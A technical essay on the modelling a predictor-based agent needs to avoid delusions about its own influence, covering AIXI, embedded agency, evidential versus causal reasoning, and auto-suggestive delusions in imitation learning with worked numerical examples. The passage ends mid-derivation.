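# What a predictor must model for an agent built on it to avoid delusions about its own influence

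## What is meant by a predictor, a boundary and a delusion

A predictor is a system that assigns probabilities to the next symbol or event given the history so far. Language models are predictors, as are the idealised induction machines that theorists of computation study. People can turn a predictor into an agent by treating its outputs as actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model that predicts a grandmaster's moves becomes a chess player once someone plays the moves it predicts.

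An agent built on a predictor changes the sequence it predicts. It has to compare what would come next under each of several actions, most of which it will never take, while a bystander's predictor only has to estimate what will come next. The agent has a delusion about its own influence if its model misjudges what would follow from the actions open to it. To rule out such delusions, it might be enough for the predictor to model the agent's inputs. The predictor might also have to model the agent's outputs, or even the physical routes by which the world affects the agent's internal workings.

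Several lines of work answer this question in part, including universal artificial intelligence (the theory of idealised agents that learn in any computable environment), causal inference, decision theory and research on agents that are part of the world they act on. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) come closest to addressing it directly in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. They argue that researchers should decide which channel a model describes before asking which variables it predicts. The channel may be the environment's response to actions, the agent's response to observations, or the stream that the two produce together.

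### The interaction loop

At step 1 the agent sends out an action a₁ and receives a percept e₁, at step 2 it sends out a₂ and receives e₂, and so on. The result is a history:

a₁ e₁ a₂ e₂ a₃ e₃ …

A percept is what the agent receives at one step. In Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it consists of an observation and a reward, a number that the agent tries to accumulate. Baltieri and colleagues use only observations. In the formulas below, h is the history up to the present step, and h a is that history followed by the action a.

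The agent's policy, π(a | h), is the probability that it takes action a after history h. The environment then produces percept e with probability μ(e | h a). An environment model, ν(e | h a), is a predictor's estimate of μ, with the action given as an input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) points out that control theory and reinforcement learning routinely treat an action this way, as an index that selects one distribution over percepts from a family, with no probability of its own. An environment model is therefore not a distribution over histories, because with two possible actions the percept probabilities sum to one for each action and to two over both.

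A policy supplies the missing factors. Multiplied together step by step, the policy and the environment model give the probability of a whole history:

P(a₁ e₁ a₂ e₂ …) = π(a₁) ν(e₁ | a₁) π(a₂ | a₁ e₁) ν(e₂ | a₁ e₁ a₂) …

The value of a policy is the reward to expect from following it, with later rewards usually counting for less. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write it with a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, where r, r′ and r″ are the next rewards after h:

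V(h) = (1 − γ) · E[ r + γ r′ + γ² r″ + … | h ]

The value of a single action averages over the percepts that might follow it, and adds to each immediate reward the value of carrying on from there:

Q(h, a) = Σₑ ν(e | h a) · [ (1 − γ) r + γ V(h a e) ]

In this formula, both the estimate ν(e | h a) and V(h a e) may be wrong. V(h a e) depends on what the agent will do later, so an agent with a perfect environment model can still misjudge an action if it mispredicts its own later actions.

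For that reason some predictors include a self-model, the part that assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions. A joint model ρ goes further and puts one probability distribution over the whole history of actions and percepts. Any such distribution splits into alternating factors:

ρ(a₁ e₁ a₂ e₂ …) = ρ(a₁) ρ(e₁ | a₁) ρ(a₂ | a₁ e₁) ρ(e₂ | a₁ e₁ a₂) …

Meulemans and colleagues call ρ(a | h) the self-model and ρ(e | h a) the environment model. The equation resembles the earlier product of policy and environment, whose two parts were specified separately, but here both parts come from a single distribution by division, ρ(e | h a) = ρ(h a e) / ρ(h a). An action can therefore change the predicted percept both through its effects and by being evidence about what kind of history the agent is in. Wyeth and Hutter show how this happens in a predictor that averages over many hypotheses. A hypothesis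 gains weight whenever it predicted the agent's action better than its rivals did, so the agent's choices help determine which hypothesis about the world dominates the average.

### Outside the environment and inside it

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to explain what it means for an agent to be part of its environment. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game that he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so the game is in effect a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he does not exist in the game. To choose, he runs through the possible inputs and picks the one that leads to the most reward.

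Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI adapts to its percepts, but Wyeth and Hutter note that nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy.

Emmy lives inside the environment that she is trying to optimise. Her action is itself a fact about that environment, and since she will take only one, it is unclear what it would mean for another to have been worse. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of an embedded agent such as Emmy. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of parts similar to the rest of the world. They warn that these features are entangled. For instance, an environment much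 larger than the agent may contain copies of it, in which case it is no longer definite which outputs are the agent's own.

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider dualism accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often false for agents in the real world, because the environment computes the agent. They give the environment a hidden state that contains information about the agent that the agent lacks, and let this state influence both actions and percepts. An action is then both a way to affect the environment and evidence about its hidden state. For example, looking at cat pictures may be a way to put off work and also a sign of bad air in the room.

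Theories differ in how far they move from Alexei towards Emmy. Self-AIXI, a later variant of AIXI, predicts its own actions but keeps its hypotheses about its policy separate from those about the environment, so Meulemans and colleagues still class it as decoupled, their word for dualistic. Their own agents weigh hypotheses about "universes", each of which describes the behaviour of agent and environment together. Everitt and colleagues concede that the agents in their framework do not model the environment as containing themselves. In Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's proposal, the most extreme that Wyeth and Hutter discuss, the agent is only a collection of bits on the memory tape of the machine that computes the world.

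### Three readings of "full boundary"

An agent's boundary is the set of variables through which the agent and the world affect each other. It includes the agent's percepts, its actions, and any unintended channels. The requirement that a predictor model the full boundary is ambiguous, because people can mean quite different amounts of modelling by it.

On the narrowest reading, the predictor models only percepts given actions. It must estimate ν(e | h a) for every action but need not predict which action the agent will take. This is all Alexei needs to know about the game, although to evaluate a move he must also work out how he will play afterwards.

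In a wider sense, a predictor predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts. It may use one joint model, or separate environment and self-models. Baltieri and colleagues caution against treating the joint model as a simple sum of the other two. Each of the three is the smallest model for its own prediction task, and a distinction between histories that matters for one task may not matter for another. For example, a summary of the past that is enough to predict observations under given actions may be useless for predicting the next action.

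The widest reading also includes side channels, which are physical routes between agent and world that are neither intended actions nor intended percepts. For example, heat can corrupt the agent's memory, or a technician can edit its program. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on how agents might represent themselves, divides the world into actions, observations, environmental states and internal states, and connects them by four maps named observe, orient, decide and execute. In this scheme, the environment affects the agent's internal state only through observations, and the internal state affects the environment only through actions. A side channel is any connection that the four maps omit.

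Even a flawless joint model over actions and percepts has no variable for such a connection. At most, its traces appear as percepts or actions that the rest of the history does not explain. The notation a₁ e₁ a₂ e₂ also lacks separate symbols for the action the agent selected and the action that reached the world, and Everitt and colleagues note that the two can differ once the environment can modify the agent's algorithm. Orseau and Ring's tape model is broader. Wyeth and Hutter grant that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that we can still learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

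The boundary changes again when a predictor imitates someone. Many predictors learn from records of another person's behaviour, such as a driver's or an expert trader's, and then act by producing what that person would probably do. The expert acted on everything they could see, but the records may omit some of it. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a trader buys and sells on private information that never enters the data. For a predictor that imitates this trader, the boundary includes everything the trader could see, even what the imitator will never receive as a percept. Ortega and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears when the imitator observes the same facts as the expert, because its own actions then give it no further evidence about those facts.

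### What counts as a delusion

An agent has no delusions about its influence if, at every history it might reach, its estimates of what each available action would cause are correct given what the agent can know. For example, an agent that calls heads on a fair coin and expects to win half the time is not deluded, even though it does not know how the coin will land. It would be deluded if calling heads made it more confident that the coin would land heads.

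The standard is demanding because "each available action" includes off-policy actions, those that the agent's own way of choosing would not produce. A model can predict everything that actually happens and still give no estimate for them. Baltieri and colleagues construct an example in which the environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, the other holds it in place, and after either action the agent sees a noisy reading of the bit. A predictor that must handle any sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because evidence about the bit keeps accumulating for as long as the agent keeps holding. But if the system is run by a simple controller that never holds more than twice before it resets, five states are enough to predict the resulting history as well as possible. Those five states contain no estimate for a third hold in a row, because the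 joint model gives that action probability zero and, as Demski and Garrabrant observe, conditioning on such an action means dividing zero by zero.

Theorists usually close this gap by assumption. Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action nonzero probability. Meulemans and colleagues require the same for every history, a condition they call "a grain of uncertainty", and note that a single hypothesis on which the whole universe is uniformly random is enough to meet it. An estimate then exists for every action, but it may be worthless. If all the other hypotheses give an action zero probability, conditioning on that action leaves only the random hypothesis, which predicts percepts no better than chance.

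The meaning of "bring about" is also disputed. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats, and an agent deciding whether to pet a kitten. Conditioning treats an action as evidence about its causes, so when the agent considers petting the kitten, its estimated probability of being infected rises. Intervening treats the action as set from outside, and therefore as evidence only about its effects, so the estimate does not change. Since petting does not cause infection, intervening looks like the right calculation here.

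Treating one's own choice as an intervention is less obviously right when an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues hold that such an agent should count its own choice to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too, which an intervening agent does not do. Demski and Garrabrant connect this disagreement to the boundary, since an agent controls both copies or only one depending on where it draws the line around itself. So in cases with copies, people who agree on all the physical facts can still disagree about whether a given agent is deluded.

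Most cases are less contentious, and much of the trouble in them comes from four errors. An agent may treat its own action as evidence about a hidden fact, as though someone better informed had chosen it. Ortega and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion. An agent may also misjudge its own future actions, for example by passing over a strong opening move in a game because it wrongly expects to play badly afterwards. It may assume that its actions take effect as chosen when something has altered them along the way or has altered the agent itself. Finally, where a prediction influences what happens, an agent may expect an outcome that does not occur once the prediction has had its effect. For example, a trusted forecast that a restaurant will be full may keep guests at home.

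## Predicting the environment alone, with actions as inputs

AIXI is the most fully developed agent whose predictor models only the environment, so it is a good test of how much an agent can get right about its own influence without modeling itself.

### How AIXI learns

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, models an environment as a computer program that reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts, and a noisy environment as a mixture of such programs. A percept can depend on the actions up to that point but not on later ones. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) calls environments that meet this condition chronological.

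AIXI spreads its belief over all computable environments. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the starting weight of an environment ν is

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight. To predict the next percept, AIXI averages over the environments:

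ξ(e | h a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(e | h a)

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this mixture as the "world model" that AIXI uses for planning. Once the percept e has arrived, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

w(ν | h a e) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h a) / ξ(e | h a)

An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did.

For example, suppose the agent faces two levers. One pays a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but the agent does not know which is which, so it gives each arrangement a weight of 0.5. If it pulls the left lever, it expects a payment with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the lever then pays, the weight on "left is the good lever" rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9. The weights changed because of the payment, not because the agent decided to pull left.

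Multiplying the updates together shows why:

w(ν | a₁ e₁ a₂ e₂ …) ∝ w(ν) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁ e₁ a₂) · …

The product has a factor for each percept but none for actions, because AIXI's hypotheses assign no probabilities to actions. An event shifts weight between two hypotheses only when they assigned it different probabilities, so the agent's own actions cannot shift the weights. An auto-suggestive delusion requires the weights to shift after the agent acts and before the world responds, so it cannot arise in AIXI.

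An agent can have a self-model and keep this protection. Wyeth and Hutter consider a mixture over policy-environment pairs, where each pair's starting weight is the policy's weight times the environment's weight. The probability of a history is then the product of a part that depends only on the policies and a part that depends only on the environments. The agent learns about its policy from its actions and about its environment from its percepts, and the environment part matches AIXI's mixture up to a constant factor. The protection comes from assuming that policy and environment are independent. Joint AIXI, a variant that uses a single distribution over whole histories, drops this assumption.

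AIXI can still be wrong about the world, especially early on. Meulemans and colleagues restate a classic theorem that if such a mixture gives some weight w(μ) to the true environment μ, its forecasts converge on the truth with probability one, even in an environment that keeps changing. The total prediction error stays below an amount proportional to log(1/w(μ)), so AIXI learns simple environments quickly. But the theorem covers only histories that the agent's own policy produces. AIXI may never correct its estimate for a lever it never pulls, and Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, notes that AIXI may not explore if it believes it could fall into an inescapable trap. Such an agent is ignorant about the lever but not deluded, so long as its estimate is reasonable given what it has seen.

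Treating actions as inputs offers less protection when someone else chose the actions in the history. AIXI's mixture includes an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call the simplest possible, in which each percept repeats the action before it. Suppose the history begins with records of a person who looked at each coin before calling it, so that call and coin always agree. After ten records, the evidence favours this copying environment over a fair coin by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. If this is enough to overcome the starting weights, the agent will mistake the caller's knowledge for control over the coin and, when it begins to make its own calls, will expect to win until its first loss.

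### How AIXI plans

A good forecast for each action does not yet settle what to do, because an action also affects what the agent will know and be able to do later. Hutter's formula for the action at step k, where m is the last step of the agent's life, is

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} max_{aₖ₊₁} Σ_{eₖ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The innermost sum runs over every program q that would output the percepts e₁ … eₘ given the actions a₁ … aₘ, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. This sum excludes programs that conflict with the percepts so far, which is how the agent learns. Each other sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each "max" picks the best action given everything that would have happened by then. These sums and maxes alternate because the agent will choose each later action after seeing the percepts before it.

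If the earlier example had a third lever that always paid 0.55, that lever would be the best choice for an agent with only one turn, since an unknown lever is worth 0.5. With two turns, AIXI works backwards from the last one. If it pulls the left lever first and the lever pays, pulling it again is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the lever does not pay, the same calculation makes the right lever worth 0.82. Starting with an unknown lever is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.82 = 1.32 in total, against 1.10 for pulling the safe lever twice. AIXI gives up 0.05 on the first turn for information about the unknown levers. It has no separate rule for exploring, and *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as implicitly solving the trade-off between exploring too much and too little.

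In this formula, every "max" after the first replaces a probability that a self-model would otherwise supply. AIXI assumes that it will take the best action at each later step. As Wyeth puts it, AIXI plans its decisions rather than predicting them. This works as long as AIXI controls its later actions, and fails if, say, radiation flips bits in its hardware.

AIXI is more a definition than a usable program, because a computer can only approach its choices in the limit. Hutter reports that one practical approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. In each case the agent is outside the game, as Alexei is.

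### Competent agents and their environment models

Hutter built an environment model into AIXI. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent cannot become generally capable without one, because anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent's policy can work out the environment's dynamics from it.

Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, and they never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a given state next or eventually, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out the steps of a repair in order or find an engineer and report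 the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside, beyond a deterministic policy that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. They do assume competence, in the form of a regret bound. For every goal of depth n or less,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible policy succeeds)

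An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, while one with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy.

The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices between bets. Let p be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent gets a goal that it can meet in two ways, both of which involve trying a in s N times. If it begins with action a, it must reach s′ on at most k of the N tries. If it begins with a different action, b, it must reach s′ on more than k tries. Its first action shows which bet it has taken.

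When k is 0, "more than k" is usually the better bet, and when k is N it is impossible to win. As k rises, an optimal agent switches from one bet to the other near the median number of successes, which is close to pN. Dividing the switching point by N gives an estimate of p. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, but the regret bound limits how far off it can be, because the bet it takes must have at least (1 − δ) times the chance of the bet it turns down. A goal with N tries has depth 2N + 1, and the resulting estimate p̂ satisfies

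|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose p is 0.3 and N is 100, so the depth is 201. For an optimal agent, the error is at most about 0.046. For an agent with δ = 0.9, the bound rises to about 0.145, and it takes 1,000 tries to bring it back to 0.046. So even an agent that often fails must carry an accurate model in its policy if it maintains that success rate on long enough goals. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, because the error can be large relative to p when p is very small. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent may never learn some unlikely transitions.

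The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent only has to reach a goal state directly after its first action, even a perfect policy may be consistent with any value of a transition probability between 0 and 1. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not its probability of success.

They also tested the extraction on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals, but at every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion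 to 1/√n. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the extraction to work, at least in a small environment that the agent can see in full.

The theorem gives a procedure for extracting a model of the environment from the agent's policy. The model gives the probability of the next state given the current state and an action, with the action as an input, as in AIXI. The theorem does not show that the agent needs a self-model, or that it consults the environment model when it plans.

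The assumptions also exclude the situations in which a self-model might matter most. If the agent sees the whole state, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of what comes next, an action can't be evidence about a hidden fact, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables in an environment it only partly observes.

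### A game against a copy

Leaving the agent out of the model has its main cost when something in the environment resembles the agent. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays once against a copy of itself. Both move at the same time, and the agent's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

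Suppose that the copy's move matches the agent's with probability q. An evidential reasoner conditions on its own move, so its expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q
defect: 1q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Cooperating is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, which means when q > 5/7, or about 0.71. A causal reasoner treats its move as an intervention that leaves the copy's move as it is. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, the expected payoffs are

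cooperate: 3p
defect: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Defecting is better by 1 + p, whatever p is. The causal reasoner therefore always defects, even when q is 1.

An agent reasons causally if it models its opponent as a separate player whose move does not depend on its own. AIXI is less predictable because its mixture also contains the mirror environment, in which the opponent's move copies AIXI's. If AIXI gives the mirror a weight of m and divides the rest equally between an opponent that always cooperates and one that always defects, cooperating is worth 3(1 + m)/2 and defecting is worth 3 − 2m, so AIXI cooperates when m is above 3/7. At m = 3/7, the opponent has a 5/7 chance of matching either move, which is the evidential threshold.

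So AIXI can cooperate, but only if its prior or earlier percepts give the mirror enough weight. Its inclination to cooperate does not increase that weight. Earlier games against the same copy may not help either, since a long run of mutual defection fits the mirror and the constant defector equally well. Wyeth expects that learning from one's own actions would affect play against copies, though he had not yet studied the case.

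### Whether correlation counts as influence

The two kinds of reasoner follow rival theories of choice. In evidential decision theory, the best action is the one that it would be the best news to learn you had taken. In causal decision theory, it is the one with the best expected consequences. Meulemans and colleagues call the causal theory more orthodox, and cite David Lewis, Allan Gibbard and William Harper for it.

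Meulemans and colleagues base their case for evidential reasoning on similarities between agents. Two AI systems may share a base model, two organisms may share genes, and agents with no common origin may arrive at the same solution to a similar task. In each case, an agent's own behaviour is evidence about what the other will do, and an agent that ignores this evidence will on average predict less accurately. They also prove that a prior favouring short programs includes this correlation, because a universe containing similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one whose agents have nothing in common. If they are right, the independence assumption that protects AIXI from auto-suggestion is a poor one for worlds with other agents.

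Evidential theorists argue that the causal calculation also gives weight to outcomes that cannot happen. Two exact copies with the same inputs never make different moves, so the payoffs 5 and 0 never occur. Agents that reason evidentially get 3 each against their copies, while agents that reason causally get 1 each.

Causal theorists can accept all this and still deny that the agent influences its copy. If a technician changed one player's move from "defect" to "cooperate" on its way out, the other player's move would stay the same. Whichever move the copy makes, the agent earns 2 or 1 less by cooperating than by defecting. On this view, cooperating to make the copy cooperate is like refusing to pet a kitten to be free of the parasite. The higher earnings of evidential pairs show that having a cooperative copy is good, but an agent cannot make its copy cooperate by cooperating itself.

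An evidential theorist can answer that the technician changes one player's move after the reasoning is over, so the interference is not a choice. If the player had chosen differently, it would have reasoned differently, and so would its copy. The kitten case differs too, since an agent that already knows how fond it is of cats may learn nothing more about the parasite from petting the kitten.

Some predictions in this game are wrong under both causal and evidential decision theory. For example, an agent that thinks its copy has a 50 per cent chance of cooperating expects 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 from defecting, but gets 1 when the copy defects too. A causal reasoner can avoid this error by using what it knows about itself to predict the copy's move. It will then expect 1, defect, and receive 1. An evidential reasoner playing its own copy will expect 3, cooperate, and receive 3.

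Both forecasts are correct, and the two theories differ only about the action the agent did not take. If the cooperating agent had defected, it would have received 5 according to the causal theory and 1 according to the evidential theory. Observing any number of games between exact copies could not show which answer is right, because both players make the same move in every game.

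## How a predictor comes to treat its own actions as evidence

AIXI's own choices cannot mislead it about hidden facts, because its hypotheses assign no probabilities to its actions. A predictor that imitates a person does assign them, and Ortega and colleagues showed that such a predictor can mistake its own guesses for evidence about hidden facts, even if it predicts the person perfectly.

A small example is a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The predictor learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew beforehand. In every record, the open box contains the prize.

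The omission does no harm while the predictor only observes the expert. The predictor has no information about which box the expert will open, so it gives each a probability of 1/2. When the expert opens box 1, the predictor infers that the prize is there and correctly predicts that the expert will find it.

When the predictor plays the game itself, it imitates the expert by sampling a box from its own forecast, which gives each box a probability of 1/2. Suppose it samples box 1. That choice enters the history, where it looks the same as a choice by the expert, so the predictor again infers that the prize is in box 1. It now assigns probability 1 to winning, as it would have if it had sampled box 2, but its actual chance of winning is 1/2.

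### The two posteriors

The arithmetic is more instructive if the expert sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose that one of two doors is right, each with probability 1/2, and that the expert picks the right one 90 per cent of the time. Let θ be the right door and a the door chosen. After the expert picks door 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ=1 | a=1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If the predictor sampled door 1 itself, this calculation is wrong. The figures 0.9 and 0.1 describe how someone with information about θ chooses. The predictor had no such information, so its probability of picking door 1, which we can call q, was the same whichever door was right:

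P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = (0.5 × q) / (0.5 × q + 0.5 × q) = 0.5

The notation do(a), from causal inference, marks the action as an intervention. Because q cancels whatever its value, intervening on an action here means leaving the action's likelihood out of Bayes' rule.

Now suppose that a signal reports whether the choice was right, and that the report is correct 80 per cent of the time. With o for the signal, the two ways of updating are

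conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

If the signal reports failure, the probability that door 1 is right becomes

conditioning: (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69
intervening: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

The predictor's forecasts and its next move differ accordingly:

| After the predictor samples door 1 | Conditioning | Intervening |
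|---|---|---|
| Probability that door 1 is right | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the signal will report success | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| Probability that door 1 is right, after a report of failure | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| Probability of choosing door 1 again, after that report | 0.65 | 0.26 |

The second row shows the delusion about influence. The predictor assigns a 74 per cent probability to a report of success, whichever door it samples, but success is reported 50 per cent of the time. The predictor can still learn when its actions are treated as interventions, because the signal still counts as evidence. As Ortega and colleagues put it, an agent can learn only from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves.

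The correction depends on the order of cause and effect. In a variant that Ortega and colleagues consider, the choice of box comes first and determines where the prize is, so the predictor can infer the prize's location from the chosen box. A language model faces both situations. If it names the heroine of its new story Anna, it should treat that name as settled in the rest of the story. But in an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model that does not know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell", and later treats its guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author. Calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what, and the text alone does not show which of these situations the model is in.

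### Why feedback may fail to correct the mistake

The predictor can become more confident in a door by picking it and failing. Suppose the right door stays the same over many rounds, and the expert's choices in each round are again 90 per cent accurate. Each time the predictor picks door 1 and conditions on having done so, it multiplies the odds in favour of door 1 by 0.9/0.1, or 9. A report of failure divides the odds by only 0.8/0.2, or 4. After three failures in a row at door 1, the predictor puts the odds at about 11 to 1 in favour of that door, when they should be 64 to 1 against.

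The predictor sometimes picks the other door, as the expert did, and this weakens its belief. When the calculation includes these switches, a false belief tends to persist if the expert is more accurate than the signal and to fade if the expert is less accurate, so a predictor trained on a better expert's records can make a worse agent.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar problem with a gambling machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1, so a pull multiplies an arm's odds against any rival by 6, while a missed payment divides them by 3. They ran each method three times, for twenty pulls each time. With conditioning, the agent pulled the same inferior arm 19 times in one run, settled mostly on a different inferior arm in another,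 and found the best arm in the last. With intervening, it was pulling the best arm almost every time by the end of all three runs.

Three runs only illustrate the problem. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied it more systematically in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, varying the expert's error rate and the reliability of the feedback. They compared the learners with the expert after 2,000 pulls, averaging over 100 trials for each setting. The learner that intervened matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The learner that conditioned matched the expert in some settings and failed completely in others, and a slight change in the error rate of either the expert or the feedback could turn success into failure. When it failed, it kept pulling the arm it had first picked at random, so it was right in one trial out of five. It succeeded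 over a wider range of feedback reliability when the expert made more mistakes, as the two-door calculation suggests.

Swamy and colleagues call this repetition "latching" and note that engineers had already seen it in self-driving cars. Those systems learned from human drivers who saw more than the car's sensors did, and the systems tended to repeat their own most recent steering or braking. In Swamy and colleagues' simulated control tasks, learners trained only on the expert's records did worse when they had access to the history. The history contains the clues that would identify the hidden fact, but it also contains the learner's own actions.

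### Familiar histories that mean something else

Researchers often attribute such failures to exposure bias, the tendency of a predictor to make errors when its own output creates a history unlike those it was trained on. *Scrutinizing the foundations* (2024), a philosophical study of auto-suggestive delusions in language models, argues that exposure bias alone does not explain these failures.

The two-door example supports this view. The history "door 1, then failure" makes up 13 per cent of the expert's first rounds, so the predictor has trained on many examples of it. Its forecast that the expert will choose door 1 next with probability 0.65 is exactly right. When the predictor itself is playing, the same history comes up 25 per cent of the time, and it now means that door 1 is probably wrong. This is a shift in the distribution of histories, which is how Swamy and colleagues treat the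 problem, but a predictor cannot correct the error by getting better at rare histories. Ortega and colleagues stress that the bias remains however flexible the model is and however many of the expert's records it learns from.

### Training with factual and counterfactual signals

Computing an intervention with a formula requires a model with an explicit θ. A neural network trained to continue sequences usually has no such variable. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training so that the network learns the corrected probabilities directly.

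Each training game begins with a random draw of the hidden fact, which the expert sees and the agent does not. At each step the agent gives a probability for every action the expert might take, and then samples an action of its own. The expert looks at the history the agent has produced and names the action they would take in that position. The agent pays a penalty of

−log P(expert's action)

so it loses little if it gave that action a high probability. This is the counterfactual signal. It is counterfactual because the expert's action never happens. The agent's own action goes to the environment, and the expert's answer plays no further part in the game. The environment then responds with an observation, and the agent pays −log P(observation) for its forecast of what it has just seen. This is the factual signal. The training procedure must also block any adjustment of the network through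 the sampled action itself, so that the action counts as something set from outside.

When the agent is trained on the two-door game, it sometimes picks door 1 and then receives a report of failure. Because the agent picked blindly, door 1 is right in only 20 per cent of these games. The expert therefore names door 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the agent minimises its average penalty by forecasting 0.26. If the agent had learned from records of the expert's own games, the best forecast after the same two events would have been 0.65. The forecasts differ because of who took the earlier actions, even though the network and the penalty can be identical.

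The general proof works the same way. The probability of a history in training is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. Since the agent never sees θ, its action probabilities are the same for every value of θ and cancel, which leaves the intervened posterior. Ortega and colleagues assume that there are finitely many actions and observations, that the hidden fact is fixed at the start, and that the network can represent the best solution.

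The drawback is that the expert has to be available during training to comment on games they did not play. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger, an earlier method of imitation learning, also requires this, but for the purpose of teaching the learner how to act in positions the expert would never have reached. Swamy and colleagues show that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to FORWARD, another earlier algorithm, when the penalty is logarithmic. They also prove that learners that interact with the environment can eventually match the expert's average performance if the history reveals the hidden fact in the long run and early mistakes do no permanent damage. The game with the prize and the frog fails the second condition because the player opens only one box.

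Ortega and colleagues left open what to do when the only data are recordings of an expert. Suppose the agent samples door 2 where the recorded expert took door 1. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that begins with door 2 doesn't help, because the hidden fact may be different in that recording, and adding more recordings doesn't solve this problem. They conclude that the designer has to supply hypotheses about the hidden facts that guided the expert.

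Conversation adds a difficulty, because a model may have to continue text that it wrote, that a user wrote, or that the two wrote in turns. Ortega and colleagues recommend giving each word two symbols, one for when the model observes it and one for when the model writes it as an intervention. Three words with two possible values each then produce 64 possible histories to learn instead of 8.

### Retraining on the predictor's own games

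Douglas and colleagues showed that a predictor can lose the delusion without an expert's help if it learns from its own actions together with their real results. Let o now stand for what the expert saw and the predictor did not, let π(a | o) be the expert's policy, and let τ(s | a, o) be the true probability of outcome s. From the expert's records, the predictor learns

Q(s | a) = Σₒ τ(s | a, o) · P(o) · π(a | o) / P(a)

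In games that the predictor plays itself, a no longer depends on o, so the last fraction equals 1 and the predictor learns

Q(s | a) = Σₒ τ(s | a, o) · P(o)

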